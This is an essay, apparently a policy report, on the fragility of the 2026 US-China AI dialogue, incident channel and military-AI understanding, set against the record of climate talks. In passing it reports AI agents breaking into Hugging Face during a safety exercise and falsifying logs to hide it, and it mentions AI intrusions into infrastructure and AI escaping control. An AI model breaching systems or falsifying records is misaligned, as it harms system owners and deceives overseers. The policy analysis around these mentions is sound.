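It is unclear whether the AI round took place on 27 November. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed that date and were working out the agenda and participants. On 24 November, a column in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described the round as due that month. By 1 December, no confirmation had emerged that officials met on the 27th. That week, China's Commerce Ministry announced the first meeting of the Board of Trade's farm working group one day after it ended, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*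 (2026). The lack of a similar announcement counts slightly against an AI round on the 27th, but a few days without news do not prove that officials postponed it.

Even without sending any experts, the governments could also say that they had kept their promise. The Korea Times took the "next exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump there that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times (2026). But the conversation lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, so it cannot have produced a reporting procedure.

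Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, expects them to decide there on planned tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of imports in each direction, and on whether to continue the wider tariff truce. Global Times reports that the presidents also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". They could include AI in the plan, but neither government has said that they will.

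### The understanding on military decisions

The most ambitious part of the arrangement, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, is known only from Bessent's remarks. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to this in Shenzhen, and called it one of the main achievements of the trip. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains it. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account has only a general sentence from Xi about human control, without any limit on military systems.

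Bessent also described the rule in three different ways. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chooses and strikes its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first version of the rule but perhaps not the other two. Centrum.cz raises a similar question about whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the rule would work or be monitored.

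This understanding covers far more than the Lima statement but is much less firmly agreed. In 2024 both governments put the same narrow rule about one class of weapon in writing. In 2026 one government's finance minister described a broad rule, and the other government confirmed only the general idea.

Even a clear rule might change little in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. He thought that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike is involved in the decision, as Bessent's words require, but may add little to it.

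| Element | Who has put it in writing | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Both governments | How either could check |
| AI dialogue (2026) | Both governments | Agenda, frequency, participants |
| Incident channel (2026) | Both governments | What an incident is, who answers, how fast |
| Humans in military decisions (2026) | Neither government | Which decisions, and how much involvement |

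### Legal form

The dialogue and the channel rest on two governments' separate announcements of what their leaders agreed. Trump did not ask the Senate or Congress to approve anything, and nothing published suggests that he made a binding executive agreement. A country that joins the Paris Agreement must stay in it for at least four years, but a president who no longer wanted the AI dialogue would have no agreement to withdraw from and could just send nobody to the next meeting.

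The published passages also contain no rule on notice or suspension. Neither government has promised to keep the incident channel working during an unrelated dispute, or to warn the other before closing it. China could suspend the dialogue with one line in a foreign ministry announcement, as it did with climate talks in 2022.

The arrangement still has some value, because an emergency channel needs little legal basis if both sides want to use it in a crisis. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, told VOA that the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, though its durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Protecting that information is difficult because a government that reports an accident with a secret model also reveals something about the model.

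### Who runs it

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired the September meeting, according to United Daily News. They also run the trade talks, which had reached their eighth round by then. The AI dialogue's leaders therefore have easy access to their presidents and other reasons to meet often, so they can discuss AI without making a separate trip. The climate working group lacked both advantages in its last months.

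But the same two men would also have to handle any tariff dispute. If one government broke off the economic consultations, the AI dialogue would stop too unless someone moved it elsewhere. A finance minister and a vice-premier for the economy are also unlikely to know much about testing AI models, so they would depend on technical staff, and neither government has named any.

Bessent and He Lifeng may both leave before long. Trump can dismiss Bessent at any time, and a new president will choose a new Treasury Secretary in January 2029. He Lifeng's five-year term as vice-premier ends in March 2028, and he is in his seventies, so China could well be the first to replace its lead in the dialogue.

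### Staff, thresholds and the law at home

Nobody has said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government seems to have announced a budget. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash.

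The specialists VOA interviewed differed on which AI incidents should trigger a notice between the two countries. Triolo thought one should be required if an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks, and said that anything involving nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

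The choice of threshold would determine how often the two sides use the channel. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and falsified logs to try to hide it. Triolo's test would have required Washington to tell Beijing, but Chan's probably would not have, since no hospital or power station went down. A low threshold would give both sides more practice in using the channel, but it would also require them to admit incidents to a rival more often.

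Governments can share information about AI incidents only if they learn of them. Triolo said that both countries would need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to tell each other. The United States has no federal law requiring this. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. That is far too slow for a crisis, and the office is not the American contact for the channel. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that California could try out cooperation with China first, because Washington might move slowly.

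Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. The rules concern attacks on networks and might not cover a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory. Still, Beijing would probably hear of an accident at a Chinese company sooner than Washington would hear of one at an American company. An American official who had to rely on a company's goodwill or on newspapers to learn of an accident could keep the promise of September 2026 in good faith and still send the warning too late.

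### Two leaders and an election

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the remark among the day's hugs and compliments, and Trump may have meant it only as another compliment. It is also a fair description of the arrangement, which depends on who is in charge. Bessent said that the new round of talks with China had begun on Trump's instructions, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. No law requires American officials to continue them under another president.

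Trump cannot be elected again, so his part of the condition will fail on 20 January 2029 at the latest, 848 days after the White House published its fact sheet. Whoever takes office then will inherit the dialogue as an unwritten practice, unless Bessent and He have put it on a firmer footing by then.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 and take control in January 2027. A hostile Congress could call Bessent to hearings, refuse money for staff or write chip controls into law, but it cannot forbid a president to talk to China. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that Trump's tone at the Shenzhen meeting showed that the midterms had not changed his basic approach to China. This seems right about Trump, but the meeting was a weak test because it took place only two weeks after the election, with the old Congress still sitting.

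Some Democrats want to restrict AI much more than Trump does. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, the representative who had been reassuring other governments at COP31, wrote that same month that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence. That is not her party's position, but a Democratic majority might at least pass the reporting law that the incident channel needs. Trump could veto it, and his opposition to rules that "control or stifle" the technology suggests that he might. The new Congress may neither strengthen the channel nor close it, but it is more likely to strengthen it on paper than to close it.

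The dialogue also rests on Trump's view of who is ahead in AI. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve these talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He also said that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support. If both are right, a better Chinese model than Washington expected could weaken the arrangement even without an election.

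### Chips, tariffs and Taiwan

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. American rules already kept the best chips out of China. Chinese companies had been renting time on them in Southeast Asian data centres to train their models, and the new rule targeted this practice, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report. Beijing called the rule "economic coercion".

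The presidents met despite the chip rule, and Xi spoke about AI safety, so China did not treat the rule as a reason to stop talking, at least not in the first few days. Bessent, who heads the American side of the dialogue, argued that competition would not affect the military understanding. In the same interview he said that American laboratories must stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He was therefore asking for China's cooperation on AI safety while defending a policy of keeping Chinese AI behind.

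China has responded to chip controls before by restricting its own exports. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which chip and weapons makers need. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for Biden's tighter controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China suspended the ban after Trump and Xi reached a trade deal in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. If Beijing wants to change US chip policy, a minerals ban is more effective than cancelling talks about AI accidents, because it hurts American companies at once, while cancelling the talks would hurt nobody immediately.

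The tariff truce from Busan ends on 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the Miami summit, and relations have cooled as the date approaches. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on its main trading partners, including a 20% tariff on China. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that it reserved the right to take "necessary measures". It was responding to the tariff, not the chip rule. The AI round, if it took place on 27 November, came a day after that reply, under the same consultations. On 30 November three American agencies warned companies that doing business in China had become riskier, and the ministry accused them of "malicious smearing". Sky News Arabia reports that Washington also says China has not kept its promise to ease supplies of rare earths.

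Bessent and He have to deal with all of these issues, though none of them is about AI safety. If the truce fails, they will have less time for the AI dialogue and less reason to do each other favours. Progress on AI will probably be one of the easier results for them to present if they save the truce.

Taiwan is the greater danger, because China has closed channels over it before. Xi told Trump in May that disagreement over the island could put relations on a dangerous path and even lead to conflict, according to The Standard's *Trump lauds biggest summit as Xi talks tackle trade Iran* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi asked the United States to "do the right thing", and Trump answered that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence.

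Trump has kept the dispute quiet partly by waiting. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, reports that in September a White House review was still holding up a sale of more than $14 billion in arms to Taiwan, and that Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". The United States now practises linkage too. But the sale gives Trump leverage only while he withholds it. If he approves it, China may look for something to suspend. In 2024 it responded to arms sales by stopping nuclear arms control talks, whose aim of preventing disasters is similar to the AI channel's. The House will also choose a new Speaker in January 2027, and a Democratic Speaker would not need Trump's permission to visit Taipei, just as Pelosi did not need Biden's.

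## Does the climate record predict how an AI arrangement would fare?

The two governments that agreed on an AI dialogue in September 2026 have let their climate talks stop three times since 2017. It is natural to expect the AI talks to go the same way, and one can set out the reasoning as an argument:

1. The governments are the same.
2. The shocks would be the same, chiefly American elections and disputes over Taiwan.
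3. An AI arrangement would have no better protection against those shocks than the climate channel had.
4. Therefore the governments would interrupt it at least as often.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the two governments want an AI arrangement no more than they wanted climate talks. If both governments want to talk, their talks can survive an election or a crisis without special protection, as the maritime safety talks between their armed forces have since Trump returned to office. This premise is the most doubtful, but the others have problems too.

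### The same governments, with other aims

Changes of president closed the climate channel because the two American parties want opposite things on climate. The parties are not yet divided this way over talking to China about AI. Biden began such talks in 2024, and Trump began a new series in 2026. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, believes that administrations of both parties recognise the need to stay engaged with China on AI.

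The change of president in 2025 still mattered. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes an administration that dropped its predecessor's efforts to win safety commitments from companies around the world. The administration saw a race between two "AI stacks", the combinations of chips and models on which other countries would build. Twenty months passed between Trump's inauguration and the September dialogue, but he did resume talks on AI, which he has never done on climate.

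At the next change of president, this time Trump's successor will have to decide whether to keep something Trump built. The decision may not depend on party. A Democrat who wanted to ban superintelligence, as Representative Ansari does, would need China's agreement more than Trump does, since an American ban alone would leave Chinese companies free to continue. A president of either party who saw AI purely as a race would have less reason to keep talking to China.

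### The same shocks, and some new ones

A Speaker's visit to Taipei would anger Beijing as much in 2027 as it did in 2022. Disputes over chip controls, stolen models and espionage, which hardly affected climate cooperation, could also disrupt the AI dialogue. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Ng that a spying scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia could revive anti-Chinese feeling in Washington.

An AI accident could itself be the shock. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". An accidental intrusion into a power grid could look exactly like an attack by a foreign government, whereas a flood would not. A government that suspected an attack might then close the channel when both sides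 most needed it.

An accident could also push the United States and China to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council similarly predicts that deadly mistakes with military AI will recur until "a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Climate change has produced no comparable scare between the United States and China, so the climate record cannot show how they would react to one.

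The one recent test was encouraging, because Xi still talked to Trump about AI safety three days after Washington tightened its chip rules in November 2026. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* suggests China held back because it hoped Trump would restrain the officials behind the new rules. That motive has little to do with AI safety and disappears when Trump leaves office. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also expected the chip rules, the unfinished tariff deal and the new politics in Washington to test the détente further.

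### Less protection than climate had

The climate channel had no clause against suspension, and the AI dialogue has none either. The AI dialogue is also tied to the trade consultations, so it could stop if they stopped.

The US–China climate talks also had the support of a treaty with nearly 200 parties, whose yearly conference brought Kerry and Xie together during the 2022 suspension. No existing AI treaty would bring the two governments together in this way. The UN created a scientific panel on AI in 2025 and holds intergovernmental meetings on the subject, but neither requires Washington or Beijing to set targets or report on them.

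One argument on the other side is that AI cooperation has already proved more durable than climate cooperation. Yaqi Li makes it in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a China Focus essay written before the September agreement. Li's main example is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University that has held twelve rounds since October 2019. It continued through the pandemic, the Taiwan crisis and two changes of American president. Private foundations fund it, and it has produced a joint glossary of AI terms, last updated in January 2026. Li contrasts this with climate cooperation, which shrank when presidents stopped sponsoring it.

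This compares unofficial work on AI with official work on climate, but unofficial climate contacts, between universities and between the former envoys, survived too. The evidence therefore favours private funding, whatever the subject, and does not show that AI is a safer subject than climate. The essay also concedes that this research rarely reaches American policymakers. The glossary could help negotiators understand each other once they meet, but it is not a channel for warning Beijing about an accident in California.

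### Military power, chips and restraint

AI directly affects military power, so the two governments might value a warning channel more or trust it less. Fear of accidents probably helps explain why the maritime talks have outlasted the climate talks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cold War example. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union. Washington gained from safer Soviet weapons, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about American weapons.

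AI safety methods are harder to share on those terms. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some also improve a model's performance, so sharing them may help a rival catch up. Tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons draw on secret knowledge, and one side could hide a backdoor in jointly built software. A government may want warnings from its rival but refuse to give any that reveal what its own models can do. In climate talks, the two sides could discuss methane leaks without this worry.

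AI development is also much more concentrated than the sources of greenhouse gases. Inspectors could not watch every boiler and car, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and they need thousands of specialised chips to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that relies on this concentration. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations, monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

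Easier checking would let two governments cooperate with less trust, but only if they agreed to limits that needed checking, and the present dialogue includes none. The concentration of chips also makes American export controls possible, which contribute to the quarrel that might end the talks. That concentration may not last. According to TechRadar, Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they may legally buy because they were trying to build their own, though he thought they were many years behind. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes the hardware more likely to spread beyond easy monitoring.

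The largest difference is what happens after the talks stop. China kept building solar farms during every interruption because they served its own economy, but restraint in AI has no such reward. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Chinese experts seem equally unwilling to slow down first. In early December 2026, DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reported that, at a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, rejected American executives' calls for a slower pace and put development above everything else.

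But some safety work would probably continue without talks. At the same forum, Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. A government benefits from knowing about accidents at home whether or not its rival tracks its own. An interruption in talks would therefore harm testing and reporting much less than it would harm an agreement to limit what companies may build.

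The comparison with climate is strongest on shocks and protection against them, because an AI arrangement would be at least as exposed as climate cooperation. It is weakest on what the governments want, because both have reasons to fear an AI accident that did not apply to a missed climate meeting.

### What the climate rate would imply

Suppose, for the sake of an estimate, that the AI dialogue faces the same risk of interruption as the climate channel did. The governments interrupted the climate channel three times in about 7.25 years of open contact, which is 0.41 times a year. If interruptions arrive at random at a constant yearly rate λ, the chance of getting through t years without one is

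e^(−λt).

The chance of four uninterrupted years is e^(−1.66), or about 19%. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three events. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.09 to 1.21 events a year, so the chance could be anywhere between 71% and 1%.

A constant rate is also the wrong model, because two of the three interruptions began on the day a new president took office, a date known years ahead. The risk is low for most of a presidential term and rises sharply at the end. It makes more sense to treat Chinese suspensions and changes of US president separately. China's suspension is one event in 7.25 years, or 0.14 a year, which gives a 58% chance of four years without another. Any four-year period also includes one inauguration, so the chance of four uninterrupted years is 58% multiplied by the chance that the next president keeps the talks going.

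| Chance that the new president ends the talks | Chance of four uninterrupted years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 6% |

Trump was the new president both times the climate talks ended this way, so the climate record offers little help in choosing a row. The choice depends on who wins the 2028 presidential election and what that person thinks of AI.

The models differ most over the period before the next inauguration. At the constant rate, the dialogue has a 38% chance of lasting from its announcement in September 2026 to that day without interruption. If only a suspension could stop it before then, the chance is 73%, but that estimate rests on a single event and its confidence interval runs from 17% to 99%. These figures apply the climate channel's risk to the AI dialogue. They are not a forecast for AI, but they show that the negotiators probably have until January 2029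 to build something that a new president would find awkward to drop.

### What a gap would cost

An interruption of a given length matters more when the subject changes quickly. Researchers measure AI progress partly by the length of task a system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The AI company Anthropic put the doubling time of this measure at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026). The 466 days between China's suspension of the climate talks and the Sunnylands statement are about 15.3 months. Over such a gap, task length would rise by a factor of

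2^(15.3/4) ≈ 14.

If the amount of work an AI system can do doubled every four months, a system that could do a day's work when the talks stopped could do nearly three working weeks' worth when they resumed. With a seven-month doubling time, it could do about four and a half days' work. The AI talks have already had a longer gap, about 28 months between Geneva and September 2026. At the four-month rate, the amount of work a system could do would grow more than a hundredfold in that time.

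The fourteenfold increase in the length of tasks a system can handle suggests how outdated an agreement could become, though it does not necessarily make the system fourteen times as dangerous. Officials who had defined a reportable incident before the break would come back to systems that could cause accidents they had not considered. On climate, by contrast, Kerry and Xie could take up the Glasgow declaration two years later with little revision, because methane still leaked in the same way.

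The harm from closing a warning channel also depends on whether an accident happens while it is closed. If one serious incident involving both countries occurs every two years on average, the chance of at least one during a 466-day break is about 47%. The chance would be higher if incidents became more common as AI systems improved.

A break in talks would do the most damage to an agreement that limited AI development. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A 15-month break would be long enough for China to pass the level at which the United States had stopped, and for the United States to go well beyond it. Finke also notes that one company completed a facility for training frontier models in about four months. At that pace, either country could build a new data centre during the break and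 have most of a year left to use it. Returning to the old limits when talks resumed would then mean giving up existing systems, which is much harder than agreeing not to build them.

### Making exit harder

The usual remedy for a change of president is to involve Congress. But a president can withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty without Congress, as the notice of withdrawal from the UNFCCC showed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles, is an even closer precedent. Finke thinks it resembles an AI limit because each side gave up a possible military advantage. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking the Senate. Some members of the House sued, and a federal court dismissed the case.

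An ordinary statute has a better record. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 has governed American ties with Taiwan under every president since Carter. A similar law on AI could fund an office for the incident channel and require companies to report accidents to it. The law could not make a president talk to Beijing, but abolishing the office would take another vote in Congress. Congress might also use its power to prevent cooperation. The Wolf Amendment, a provision in its yearly spending laws, has barred NASA from working directly with China without special clearance since 2011, which is longer than most of the cooperation described so far has lasted.

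A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, and a statute would reduce flexibility. If lawmakers wrote a technical definition of an incident into the law, they would have to keep amending it, so they would do better to legislate the duty to report and let officials define an incident.

A longer notice period addresses abrupt exit and can give others time to bargain. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and reversed the decision before the notice period ended, though it left ten years later. The right length for AI is hard to choose. Finke recommends four months, which is shorter than the notice in most of the 86 international agreements he compares it with. He worries that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up, and he wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. A year's notice,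 as in the Paris Agreement, would allow three doublings at the four-month rate. A government that feared being overtaken might then cheat instead of waiting.

A notice period doesn't help if a government stops cooperating without formally withdrawing. In 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, instead of using the withdrawal clause, which required three months' notice.

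A fixed term would better protect an agreement from a change of president. Finke suggests that an agreement on limits should run for five years, while a new organisation works out when it is safe to relax them. The two governments could then extend it by two years or let it end. A five-year term that began in 2027 would cover the first three years of the next presidency, and the new president would have to act to end it early. A fixed term has also helped to preserve the US–China science agreement. The drawback is that companies that expect the limits to expire will prepare to race as the term ends.

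### Keeping warnings open, and keeping staff

The two governments could guard against a suspension over Taiwan by agreeing to keep exchanging incident warnings during disputes over any other issue. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute, has argued for a minimum framework that survives rivalry, and such a promise would be its obvious core.

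The two countries' record on crisis communication is discouraging. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022, and in November 2023 the governments agreed to restore it, but they have made little use of it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and Beijing declined. Chinese officials have long suspected that hotlines encourage the United States to take risks close to China by making those risks seem manageable.

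Russia and the United States have done better. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would continue to notify the United States of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Having a separate agreement probably made this easier, because Russia could retaliate against the United States without stopping the notifications. An AI incident channel could likewise have its own short agreement, separate from the AI dialogue and the trade talks. The United States and China have an opportunity to write one, because they agreed in September 2026 to finish a memorandum on military crisis communication.

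The drawback is that each side gives up a way to punish the other and must share information with a rival during a crisis, when it would most want secrecy. A clause could not force Beijing to answer the telephone, but it would make refusing harder to justify, because China could no longer describe the refusal as one countermeasure among several.

Permanent technical staff could help keep an AI arrangement from lapsing, as the climate working groups did. Paul Triolo, the consultant who discussed notification thresholds with VOA, suggested that dedicated staff could work within existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Ng that frequent summits are worthwhile if they build enough institutional capacity "to reduce the need for presidential intervention in every dispute".

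The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes a joint research body modelled on the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded near Vienna in 1972, while American forces were fighting in Vietnam. The institute still exists. The article's case would be stronger if it added that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences used private money to maintain the country's membership after the Reagan administration withdrew government support in the early 1980s. The joint US–China clean energy research centre had no such backer and closed in 2020. Staff and laboratories seem to delay the end of cooperation, and a second source of money may prevent it.

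Joint staff cannot guarantee that the work stays the same. In June 2025, as the China Focus essay records, the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, keeping the institution but changing its emphasis. Joint staff would also be expensive to vet, and anyone who understood the other side's models well enough to be useful would interest both countries' intelligence services.

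### What the two sides could usefully discuss

Most researchers who favour talks would start with something small. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, argue from the historical record that dialogue can coexist with strategic rivalry. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and shared protocols the safest subjects for joint technical research. The Joint Verification Experiment is a good precedent for work on verification. American and Soviet scientists tested ways of measuring each other's nuclear explosions, and their work helped later arms control. The United States and China could do similar work on AI before they agreed on anything to verify.

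Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim for now was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do about them domestically. Sheng (2025), in *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?*, prefers a "transactional" dialogue on strategic stability. This might suit Trump, but such a bargain is easy to suspend because it is easy to link to other bargains.

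Gilad Abiri's proposal in Caixin fits the climate record better. He wants the dialogue to address what developers must do before releasing a system. If the two governments agreed on similar requirements, each could impose them on its own companies, and the rules would remain in force even if the meetings stopped. The Sunnylands promise to cover all greenhouse gases in the 2035 targets survived in this way, while the joint projects did not. Dialogue Earth, an environmental publication, concludes from three decades of climate cooperation that strong domestic policy and bilateral engagement reinforce each other.

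Domestic testing rules would not restrain a government that wanted to race, so some researchers want binding limits on both countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) rejects the view that such a race is inevitable and warns that unless the superpowers work together, AI could escape human control and "all humanity loses". Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". His judgement is about present politics and does not show that the warning is wrong.

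### The case against relying on two powers

Even a durable agreement between Washington and Beijing might not be enough. Scher and colleagues, who want the two countries to lead, estimate that without global enforcement the next closest developer would undo it, probably within a couple of years. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, the other members continued to file targets, but a bilateral AI agreement would end if either country left.

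Adding parties would address both problems but create others. A minority could block a text that nearly everyone else would accept, as can happen at the climate conferences. More officials would have access to sensitive information, and governments with no advanced AI might demand money or technology in return for joining.

A treaty with several members can still end when one major power leaves. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of five countries. Japan gave notice in 1934, and under the treaty's terms this ended the limits for all five at the end of 1936. The Paris Agreement has no such rule, so one country's departure leaves the others bound. An AI agreement could also keep the remaining members bound, but they would have good reason to leave if the United States or China left.

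Scher and colleagues propose a compromise in which the two countries start as the only members of an executive council and admit others with significant power over AI development. The council could change the rules quickly, which a conference of 200 governments could not, but any dispute between its two founders could disrupt the agreement. Other members could keep inspectors employed and continue holding meetings during a dispute, as the UN climate system did in 2022, but they could not make up for either country ceasing to restrain its AI development.
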